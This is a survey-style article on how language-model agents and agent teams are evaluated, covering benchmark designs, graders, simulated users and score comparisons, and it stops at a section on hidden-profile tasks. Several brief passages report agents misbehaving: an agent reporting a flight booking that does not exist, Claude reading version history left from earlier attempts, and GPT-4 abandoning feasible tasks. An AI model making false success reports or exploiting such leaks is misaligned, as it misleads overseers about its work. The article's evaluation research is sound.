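# Evaluating single-agent and multi-agent language-model systems: benchmarks, metrics and judges since 2023

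## What an agent evaluation consists of

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions such as searching the web, editing a file or querying a database. After each action, it uses the result to choose the next one. Developers can run one agent alone or connect several to divide the work, check each other's output or debate the answer. Researchers evaluate these systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

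Since 2023, researchers have published conflicting scores on whether teams of agents outperform single agents. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks tested, the method for judging whether a task is done, and the amount of computation each system may use.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system with four symbols, S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment, the software they act in, such as a file system or a website. C is the communication topology, which specifies which agents can send messages to which. Ω is the orchestration policy, which sets the rules for combining the agents' outputs, letting a coordinator overrule the others, and stopping. A single-agent system has one member in A, and a multi-agent system has two or more.

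Every agent runs the same loop, starting with a history h that contains only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action α = π(h), usually a tool call, where π is the agent's decision function. The environment returns an observation o = E(α), and the program around the model appends the action and observation to the history before the next turn. When the history grows longer than the model can read at once, the program truncates it.

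Kim and colleagues count a model that criticizes and then rewrites its own draft as a single agent, because everything happens in one sequential loop with one history. That history contains everything used to write the draft, so the model can criticize it without passing messages between the two roles. Separate agents have access to each other's work only through the messages they exchange.

Repeated sampling is harder to classify. In self-consistency, a program puts the same question to one model several times, say five, and takes the most common answer. Kim and colleagues treat agents that work in isolation and pool their outputs as a multi-agent system. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) instead defines a thread as a series of model calls, each of which reads only the task and that thread's earlier outputs, and counts a system as multi-agent when some call reads another thread's output.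 Under this definition, a fixed vote over five threads is single-agent, but adding a sixth call that reads all five answers and writes a final one makes the system multi-agent.

The choice affects the size of published gains. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), copies of ChatGPT read one another's answers and revised their own. On grade-school mathematics, one copy scored 77%, a majority vote 81% and debate 85%, each plus or minus about four points. The paper's table lists the vote as multi-agent. If the vote is instead treated as the single-agent baseline, debate's lead shrinks from eight points to four. *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "agents" even more broadly, since they can be just samples from one model, up to 40 of them, followed by a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's line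 is more useful for deciding whether communication helps, because a vote involves no communication.

### Five standard designs

Kim and colleagues compare five designs, chosen so that each adds or removes one kind of contact between agents. In the table, k is the number of turns per agent, n the number of agents, r the number of rounds led by an orchestrator (a coordinating agent), d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of direct exchange between workers. The last column shows how the number of model calls grows, not how many are made exactly.

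| Design | Who exchanges messages | How the final answer forms | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No one | The agent gives it | k |
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | nk + 1 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator assigns work, checks it and combines it | rnk + r |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other | The agents debate towards consensus | dnk + 1 |
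| Hybrid | The orchestrator and workers, plus some workers directly | The orchestrator combines the work | rnk + r + p |

If each agent gets ten turns per round, a single agent makes about 10 calls and an independent team of three makes about 30. A centralized or decentralized team of three makes about 60 over two rounds. For a fair test, researchers have to give each team member fewer turns or the single agent more.

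A task from PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, shows the difference in practice. A single agent needs three turns to craft a diorite wall. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite, laid out two by three), moves the diorite to the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. In the centralized run described by Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator tells one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup takes an instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so delegating the first two jobs saves no time. The messages about them still consume tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill model use. This task suits a team poorly. Financial research suits the centralized design much better because workers can search news and company filings at the same time. Across 260 configurations, the effect of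 adding agents ranged from large gains to large losses.

Papers name these designs differently. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, sort orchestration into centralized, distributed and hybrid. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) has five designs too, but with "sequential" and "dynamic" in place of single and hybrid. Its centralized team consists of three specialists that work in parallel and pass their outputs to a summarizer, with no orchestrator to assign work. Findings about "centralized" teams in two papers may therefore concern different designs.

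### The parts of an evaluation

An agent evaluation consists of a task, an environment, a scaffold, a trajectory, a grader, a metric and a comparison, and a flaw in any of them can make the result misleading. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes many of the known failures.

A task is a single test case with an instruction and a criterion for success. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own when the instruction required a script without specifying its location but the tests checked only one path. The environment is the setting in which the agent acts, and it should be reset to the same clean state before every attempt. In some of Anthropic's internal tests it was not, and Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

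The scaffold is the code around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so a restrictive scaffold can lower a capable model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the tasks and grading and made the scaffold less restrictive, so the increase reflects both the fixes and the scaffold change.

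As an agent works, it leaves a record called a trajectory. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents the trajectory of an agent that uses a web browser as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action and each r is the reasoning behind that action. For a team of agents, the record also has to include their messages. Reading only the last line of a trajectory can be misleading, because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

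The grader judges the finished run. It may be a program, a person, a language model or another agent, and it can reject a correct answer, as when CORE-Bench's grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity (an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability under test) from outcome validity (the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task).

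A metric combines many verdicts into one number, and the choice of metric can make the same runs look impressive or worrying. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 42%.

The final step is comparing systems, and unequal resources distort this step the most. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) points out that a test that allows both sides the same number of environment steps gives a team of N agents roughly N times the computation of a single agent.

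### Static question sets and agentic tasks

Three question sets recur throughout this literature. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and HumanEval of short programming exercises. All three are static, meaning that the model receives everything it needs at the start and answers once. HumanEval's grader runs the code, but in the standard test the model is not shown the result and cannot revise its answer.

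Kim and colleagues distinguish agentic tasks by three properties: later actions depend on what earlier ones revealed, some of the necessary information is hidden until the agent looks for it, and the agent has to revise its plan as evidence comes in. Fixing a bug in an unfamiliar code repository has all three.

Kim and colleagues also offer a formal test. Let V be the best expected score that any interactive strategy can reach on a task, and V₁ the best that any single pass through a model can reach. The task is agentic if (V − V₁) / V exceeds a threshold δ. With V = 0.60 and V₁ = 0.15, for example, interaction accounts for 75% of the attainable score. No one can compute either maximum, and δ varies by task, so the formula works better as a definition than as a measurement. In practice, they chose benchmarks on which current models do badly in one shot. A task that takes many steps today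 may need only one with later models, and would then no longer count as agentic.

Early evidence for multi-agent systems came mostly from static test sets. Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU, chess moves and short biographies. *MetaGPT* (2023), a framework for collaborating software agents, reported 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, both sets of short programming problems. Li and colleagues used GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval, a harder mathematics set and a chess exercise. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) included MMLU and HumanEval among its benchmarks.

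This pattern probably has several practical reasons. Short answers are easy to vote on, since a program can count how many agents chose option B. Code is harder to vote on, so Li and colleagues had to replace counting with a measure of textual overlap between programs. Static questions are also cheap to run, which matters when the method multiplies the number of calls. Du and colleagues mostly stopped at three agents and two rounds because of the cost, although adding more of either improved results. Precedent also played a part, as Li and colleagues justified most of their test sets by citing earlier papers that had used them. Finally, interactive benchmarks were very hard in 2023. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, reported a success rate of 14.41% for GPT-4 and 78.24% for people.

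Results from static benchmarks transfer poorly to interactive tasks. A majority vote can correct a stray error when five agents answer the same question separately, but not when they change files or web pages. In interactive tasks, an early error changes what the other agents find, the agents' beliefs about the environment diverge, and there is no final list of answers to vote on.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, criticized debate research for using weak baselines and test sets that hardly overlapped between papers. They tested methods on a shared set of nine widely used benchmarks, all of them static. Researchers still use such benchmarks even though the questions have become too easy to distinguish systems well. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that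 going from 15 candidate agents to 20 raised GSM8K accuracy from 98.9% to 99.2%, while token use grew by about a quarter. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses harder versions of the same families of questions to avoid such ceilings.

Agentic benchmarks do not necessarily test teamwork either. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 98% of the tasks they sampled from two popular ones, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, as single or mainly serial work.

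### How graders err

Suppose an expert has established which runs truly succeeded. A true positive is a successful run that the grader passes, and a false positive is a failed run that it passes. A false negative is a successful run that it fails, and a true negative a failed run that it fails. Two ratios follow:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reported successes that are real;
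- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real successes that the grader reports.

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 web-agent trajectories and compared the labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. The graders' overall precision was 83.8% and their recall was 55.9%. For every 100 runs the experts judged successful, the graders reported about 67 successes, of which 56 were real and 11 were not, so they understated the agents' success rate by about a third.

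Which error matters more depends on how the grades are used. Developers who train a new model on successful runs want high precision, to keep failures out of the training data. When two systems are compared, a grader that errs more often against one of them can distort the result. For example, an exact-match rule could fail a multi-agent team because its last agent reworded a correct answer, while passing a single agent that kept the expected wording. The gap would look like a difference in ability. Precision also depends on how often the tested agents succeed. If they rarely do, failures passed by mistake can make up a large share of the reported successes, even when the grader wrongly passes only a small fraction of failures.

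### From answer matching to agent judges, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Du and colleagues could still argue for debate almost entirely with questions that had known answers. Executable environments became prominent that summer, with *WebArena* in July and *AgentBench* in August. SWE-bench and GAIA followed in the autumn, and τ-bench in 2024. Model judges developed over the same period. Zheng and colleagues used them on chatbots in 2023, and in 2024 He and colleagues and Pan and colleagues applied them to web agents. *Agent-as-a-Judge* appeared in October 2024. In 2025, researchers examined the graders and comparisons themselves, in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (April), a checklist by Zhu and colleagues (July) and a study by Kim and colleagues (December).

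## Single-agent benchmarks and the environments they run in

Most executable benchmarks published since the summer of 2023 test one agent at a time. They differ mainly in the environment, which determines what tasks are possible, how closely another laboratory can repeat a run, and what evidence the grader has when the agent stops. If an agent changes a shop's database, for example, a program can compare the result with the correct one, whereas a search of the open web leaves little to grade except the agent's answer.

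### The main families

AgentBench is a suite of eight environments, including an operating-system shell, a database, a card game and an online shop. Testing a model in several environments shows whether its ability carries over between them, although an average score across such different tasks is hard to interpret. Later designers mostly picked one kind of environment and built it in more detail.

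*WebArena* runs its own copies of websites: a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and an administration system for an online store. It also includes a map, a copy of Wikipedia and a few simple tools. Its developers chose these types of site after sorting about 200 entries from their own browser histories. The 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so many are variations of one another. Other web benchmarks, such as Online-Mind2Web, send the agent to live sites.

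Question-answering benchmarks also use the live web. GAIA has 466 questions with short factual answers, and finding an answer may take browsing, reading a file and some arithmetic. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

SWE-bench tests repository repair using 2,294 problem reports ("issues") that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects later fixed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers judged solvable and fairly tested. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line in a container and a task such as compiling a program or configuring a server. OSWorld gives the agent a desktop computer to operate by mouse and keyboard, with 369 tasks in nine application domains (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026, *WebArena-Pro*). TheAgentCompany simulates a small firm, with internal websites and colleagues played by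 language models, and sets 175 office tasks.

In the last family of benchmarks, agents hold conversations in which they must follow a written policy. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents serve customers of a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks), and a language model plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting.

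| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Number | Realism | Reproducibility | Grader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | New and existing datasets | 8 environments | Mixed, from shells to games | High | A separate metric per environment | The average hides where a model fails |
| WebArena | Developers' own ideas for tasks | 812 | Working copies of real site software | High if the sites are reset | Text, page and database checks; a model for flexible answers | Vague instructions |
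| GAIA | Questions written by people | 466 | Live web, real files | Limited, since pages change | Match with a short answer | Only the answer counts |
| BrowseComp | Questions written backwards from an answer | 1,266 | Live web | Limited | A model compares the answers | Answers can leak onto the web |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real GitHub issues | 500 | Real code and bugs | High | The project's tests | The fixes are public |
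| Terminal-Bench | Contributors' tasks | 89 in version 2.0 | Real command-line tools | High | Tests on the final state | Few tasks |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer jobs | 369 | Full desktop, real applications | Fairly high | Scripts that inspect the final state | Slow to run |
| TheAgentCompany | Typical office jobs | 175 | Simulated firm | High, except for colleagues' replies | Checkpoints with partial credit | Model-played colleagues |
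| τ-bench | Hand-written scenarios | 165 | Simplified databases and rules | The data reset; the customer varies | Final database, required facts | The score depends on the simulated customer |
| τ²-bench telecom | Faults combined by a program | 114 | Mock phone | As for τ-bench | State of the phone | Artificial faults |

### A web task from reset to score

In one WebArena task, the agent must post a question on a forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". Before the run, the evaluator deletes the forum's container and starts a new one from the original image, a package holding the site's code and data. The reset takes from a few seconds to a minute and restores the same 127,390 posts in 95 sub-forums. A saved cookie logs the agent in as an active member.

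At each turn the agent receives the page's address, the list of open tabs and the page's content. The content can be a screenshot, raw HTML or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. Every element has a number, so the agent can press a button by giving its number. The agent has to find the New York sub-forum, open the posting form, fill it in and submit it. In the original experiments, *WebArena* allowed 30 actions per run. The program stopped a run early after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

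The grader then looks up the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its body contains "a car in NYC". The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent's route through the site doesn't affect the score, but the post must include that phrase. A post containing the question "Is a car necessary in NYC?" would fail, although most people would accept it.

Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a telephone number that the shop does not list, and the agent should answer "N/A". At launch, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks when a line in the prompt told it to stop if a task looked impossible. Removing that line raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to the 14.41% mentioned earlier.

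### A bug fix from reset to score

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline character. This happened because the pattern that checks usernames used a dollar sign, which in Python matches both at the end of a string and just before a final newline.

The agent gets the report and a container with Django's code from before the fix. It searches the code, finds the two affected patterns and replaces the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only at the true end of the string. It can write and run its own tests, but it does not see the tests used to score it.

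When the agent stops, the evaluation program saves its changes as a patch and applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository. It then adds the tests that Django's developers wrote for the real repair and runs two groups of tests. Those that failed before the repair must now pass, which shows that the bug is gone, and those that passed before must still pass, which catches a patch that breaks something else. The agent scores 1 only if every test in both groups passes.

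### A customer-service task from reset to score

Each τ-bench run starts with a fresh copy of a database. In the retail domain, the database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can read the store's policy and call 15 tools, seven of which change the data. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task that Yao and colleagues describe, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as sad, in debt and very brief. The shop lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to discover that the two requests conflict. It must look up the order and calculate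 that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. Then it should return the bottle and refund the right credit card.

The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop marker. The grader multiplies two scores, r = r_action × r_output, each either 0 or 1. The action score is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce. The output score is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the right return but never mentions "41.64" scores 0. An agent that makes the return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the policy but can still score 1.

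This method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction did not specify which card Mei wants to use, two equally good conversations could end with different database contents. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked whether each task with a low success rate was ambiguous.

### How simulated users change the score

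Simulated users are always available and cheaper than human testers, who never repeat a conversation exactly, but they make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations and found simulator errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. The errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted the goal. These failures counted against the agent's score.

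The choice of user simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 τ-bench retail tasks three times with each of four simulators. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude model may simulate customers better, or the tasks may have been in its training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

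Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer, and the same agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with participants in the United States. This figure is not directly comparable with 67.0% or 75.9%, because the participants worked on a subset of 18 tasks with a larger share of hard ones. The subset has three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never solved in five simulated runs to tasks it always solved. The agent's average success on the subset with the simulated user is therefore 50%, about five points higher than with the US participants.

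That gap is small because larger differences at individual levels of simulated success, averaging 15.1 points, partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times in five. Some of the difference comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so a few "impossible" tasks would have looked easier on a second try with any customer.

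Differences among the participants were as large as those among simulators. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. In 45 failed conversations of each type, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. Real customers more often misunderstood or left something out. A developer who studies only simulated failures could therefore work on the wrong problem.

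Newer agents' scores still depend on the user simulator. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that one GPT-5.5 agent averaged between 0.644 and 0.796 depending on which simulator played the user, with a spread of 0.298 on the retail tasks alone. Its results also show why developers cannot identify a bad simulator from the agent's score. The most common simulator failure lowered the agent's pass rate by only about four points on average. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulators whose own quality scores were 0.474 and 0.737.

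*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also replaces the simulator with people while keeping the agent and grader fixed. Summarising such studies in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) write that many general-purpose models are too cooperative as customers, which inflates success rates. A simulator can also favour one system over another. In one setting of Yang and Shi's own experiment, a team and a single agent tied with one simulated user, but the team led by ten points with another. Anyone comparing two systems on these benchmarks should therefore at least use the same simulator for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second simulator.

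### Dual control, when the user also holds tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, while the customer just talks. In technical support, the customer also has to act, by restarting the device or changing a setting. τ²-bench's telecom tasks reproduce this with what Barres and colleagues call dual control. The agent has 13 tools for the company's customer records, and the simulated user has 30 for a mock phone.

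Barres and colleagues describe the setting as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several decision-makers who each see only part of a shared situation. The state consists of the company's records, the condition of the phone and the conversation history. At each turn, either the agent or the user calls a tool or sends a message. A tool call can change the state, and only the caller sees the result. The agent therefore learns what the phone shows only if the user reports it.

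A program assembles the tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it, a set of tool calls that repairs it and a test for success. In a simple task, the program switches on airplane mode, the user has to switch it off, and the test checks whether the phone has service. The program generated 2,285 tasks by combining faults, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program also confirms that a partial repair does not solve any task.

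Tools also make the simulated user more reliable, because it can check what its phone displays instead of generating a made-up answer. Annotators found simulated-user errors in 16% of telecom conversations, and errors that ruined the task in 6%. Both rates are less than half those for airline conversations.

To measure how the user's involvement affects success, Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no user, giving the agent all the tools. Success was lower with a user than without one, by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. They attribute the drop to communication and coordination. But the agent working alone also received a ticket summarizing the problem and the criteria for success, so part of the drop may come from losing that information. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, both models' success rates were close to zero when a user was involved.

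A simulated user with tools is a model-driven agent, so in that sense these conversations involve two agents. Barres and colleagues still treat the benchmark as a single-agent test. The user follows instructions and does not have to reason about the solution, and the score measures how well the agent guides the user.

### Live sites and frozen copies

Live websites make a web test as realistic as it can be, but evaluators cannot control them. *WebArena* notes that sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and change their content and settings without notice. If one system is tested in March and another in June, a difference in their scores may come from changes to the websites. Questions can also become unanswerable. *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live sites, and dropped every question whose source page had disappeared or no longer contained the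 answer, which left 420. Two papers that apply such a filter at different times will report scores for different sets of questions under one name.

A self-hosted copy of a website keeps the software and data constant, but it becomes outdated and covers less than the live web. An agent tested on WebArena today still reads Wikipedia as of May 2023, uses a map of only the northeastern United States, and never encounters a redesigned page or a bot check. High WebArena scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent handles today's web than of how well it navigates websites in general.

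Freezing does not guarantee reproducibility either. *Web$hell* also used WebArena-Verified, a corrected release of the benchmark, but could run only 789 of its 812 tasks because the other 23 depend on a Wikipedia file that would not download. Kerboua and colleagues point out that in WebArena and its close relatives, changes made during one task remain for the next unless someone resets the site. If an agent deletes a product review in one task, the correct answer to a later question about reviews may change. The order of the tasks then affects the score, and parallel runs can interfere with each other. WebArena-Pro restores every application before each task to prevent this.

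A frozen copy of a website is usually better for comparing two systems because both face the same conditions, but some live testing is hard to avoid when predicting how an agent will do in ordinary use. Researchers who compare systems on live sites can reduce the effect of site changes by running both over the same days and publishing the list of questions that still worked.

### How few benchmarks score intermediate steps

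The three tasks traced above each end in a single score of 0 or 1, which is typical. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts 44 agent benchmarks from February 2023 to February 2026 by how often they grade a run. Thirty grade it once, at the end, ten grade several milestones, and four grade every turn. The collection is not exhaustive, but it includes all the main benchmarks in this section, of which only TheAgentCompany gives credit for milestones.

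This is largely because grading every step takes a lot of time and money. A run can exceed a hundred steps, and an annotator may need hours just to learn the rules of a task. Using a strong model as the grader is expensive too. Many steps have several acceptable choices, so there is no obvious answer key.

A final score can hide large differences between failed runs. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) divided each task into subgoals that a reviewer could verify, and measured progress after every step as the share of subgoals reached. Some failed runs had completed most of the work, while others had reached the correct state and then spoiled it by continuing. Both types score 0, as does an agent that never finds the right page. For a team of agents, a final score loses even more information because it doesn't show which member made the mistake.

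### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Launch scores are now mostly out of date. When the original τ-bench was released, GPT-4o solved about 61% of its retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. In 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, put the best text agents at about 85%. Scores on τ²-bench's telecom tasks have risen even faster. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them at launch in June 2025, while Oh and colleagues measured 96.5% for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. That leaves almost no room to tell strong systems apart, but laboratories still use the benchmark. Oh and colleagues chose their two domains, retail and telecom, to match Google's 2026 evaluation of its own models.

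Comparing scores across papers still requires care. Barres and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 scored 74% on retail and 34% on telecom. Oh and colleagues obtained 50.9% and 51.7% with the same model, but they used Kimi-K2.5 as the simulated user instead of GPT-4.1 and ran each task once instead of four times, so the simulator may explain only part of the difference. Runs that follow the same setup agree much more closely. Yang and Shi got 80.7% from Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, compared with 82.5% on the public leaderboard.

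The airline tasks themselves needed repair. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard warns that 24 of the original 50 have faults such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, and offers a cleaned set of 26. τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026, includes fixes contributed by users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It also makes the benchmark harder in two ways:

- τ-Knowledge adds a bank whose rules the agent has to look up. The bank has 698 documents, and Sierra calculates that a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. According to *τ-Knowledge* (2026), even some of the tools are described only in the documents, so the agent must find them before it can use them.
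- τ-Voice turns 278 of the existing tasks into spoken conversations. With background noise and varied accents, voice agents in the original *τ-Voice* experiments kept only 30–45% of the ability of text agents. The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build the customer-service agent themselves. The builder receives a firm's handbooks, emails and call transcripts, can question a simulated client, and must keep running costs within a budget. It is scored on the finished agent's success with simulated customers. The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, reached 23.9%, while a reference agent written by experts reached 82.2%. Because the old airline and retail rules are public, Shi and colleagues changed every value in them so that a model could not succeed by remembering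 the originals.

Researchers have also corrected and extended WebArena. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified as a version with audited tasks and answers, fixed graders and versioned data. *WebChoreArena* (2025) adds 532 longer chores that require memory and calculation, with clearer instructions. But scores labelled "WebArena" do not always come from the same grader. *Surfer 2* (2025), for example, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for part of its grading.

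It is uncertain how much room for improvement remains on web tasks. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena, and the automatic grader passed 30.9% in the best setting. Human reviewers raised this to 38.2%. The agent read simplified HTML and could take at most 25 actions, so the result reflects that scaffold as well as the model. Kerboua and colleagues report a best score of 62.3% on WebArena-Pro, whose 300 tasks cover 20 applications and include audio and video. GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code both reached that score. The best agents using a generic scaffold scored 30.3%, but they used other models, so the scaffold's contribution to the gap is unknown.

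SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value for comparing the strongest models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. Other successors use larger tasks. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a program's documentation and a working copy of the program, and must rebuild it from scratch. Shi and colleagues cite ProgramBench as the closest precedent for their own work.

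The other families have new versions too. OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, came out in 2025, and Terminal-Bench moved to version 2.0 that autumn. Gaia2 builds on GAIA with environments that change while the agent is working, and it scores milestones. Gym-Anything offers more than 10,000 computer-use tasks in 200 environments. Language models generated both the tasks and their graders, which solves the shortage of tasks but gives people far more to check.

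## Benchmarks for teams of agents and measures of coordination

Researchers often test teams of agents on the same benchmarks as single agents, including GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A team's score on these benchmarks is good evidence about teamwork only if the tasks contain work that several agents can share. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of how many tasks contain such work.

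They drew 50 tasks at random from each benchmark and looked for branches, which they defined as pieces of work that have their own checkable result and can progress before needing anything from the rest of the task. Looking up a fact or completing one stage of a single repair doesn't count as a branch.

| Benchmark | Single or mainly serial work | Independent branches | Interdependent branches | Unclear |
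|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 49 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Language models assigned these labels. DeepSeek-Flash proposed them and GPT-6 Astra changed 52 of the 150, so many cases were evidently not clear-cut. The samples are also small. A count of 49 in 50 is compatible with a true share as low as 89%, though even then serial work would still make up most of GAIA and SWE-bench Verified.

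If a team's success rate were 20 points higher than a single agent's on tasks with branches, and the same on all others, the team's overall lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would be 4.8 points, because 12 of the 50 sampled tasks have branches. On GAIA the lead would be 0.4 points. Chance alone can easily move a score on 466 questions by two points, so a large advantage in dividing work would not show up in GAIA scores.

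A team can still beat a single agent on serial tasks, because one agent may spot a mistake in another's patch or several may attempt the same problem separately. But a single agent can get similar benefits by reviewing its own work or trying several times. Whether a team beats a single agent on GAIA is therefore weak evidence of how well its agents can divide work.

### Assigned roles and conflicting goals

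A benchmark for teams can give each agent a role. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) has six scenarios in which each agent has a profile and a set of other agents it may contact. In four of them the agents share a goal, which is to write a research proposal, build a structure in Minecraft, find the fault in a database, or develop software. The database scenario has five agents, each specializing in a different possible cause of the fault.

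The agents' goals conflict in the other two scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. Werewolf is a party game in which a few werewolves hide among villagers and kill at night, while the villagers vote by day to expel a suspect. Among the villagers, the seer can learn a player's identity, the guard can protect someone, and the witch has an antidote and a poison. The model under test plays the villagers, and GPT-4o always plays the werewolves so that every model faces the same opponent. A full game's result is the number of surviving villagers minus the number of surviving werewolves. In one game the villagers lost because the seer and the witch were too cautious about sharing what they knew.

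Werewolf needs separate agents, because one agent playing every role would know who the werewolves are. Assigning a project manager and an engineer to a coding task does not mean the task needs more than one agent. Zhu, Du and colleagues ran some of their research tasks with a single agent. Results from role-based scenarios therefore show how well a model works within a given organization, but not whether the task required multiple agents.

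An agent may fail at teamwork only because it lacks a basic skill. BattleAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark set in a battle game, therefore tests agents in seven stages at three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, one agent has to navigate. At the middle level, two agents carry out a task together, and at the highest, several agents cooperate and compete. If a model already fails at navigation, its poor results in the team stages are not evidence of poor cooperation.

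### Evidence split between agents

Hidden-profile tasks give each agent only part of the evidence, so the agents have to communicate. Psychologists first used the design to study discussions in human groups.

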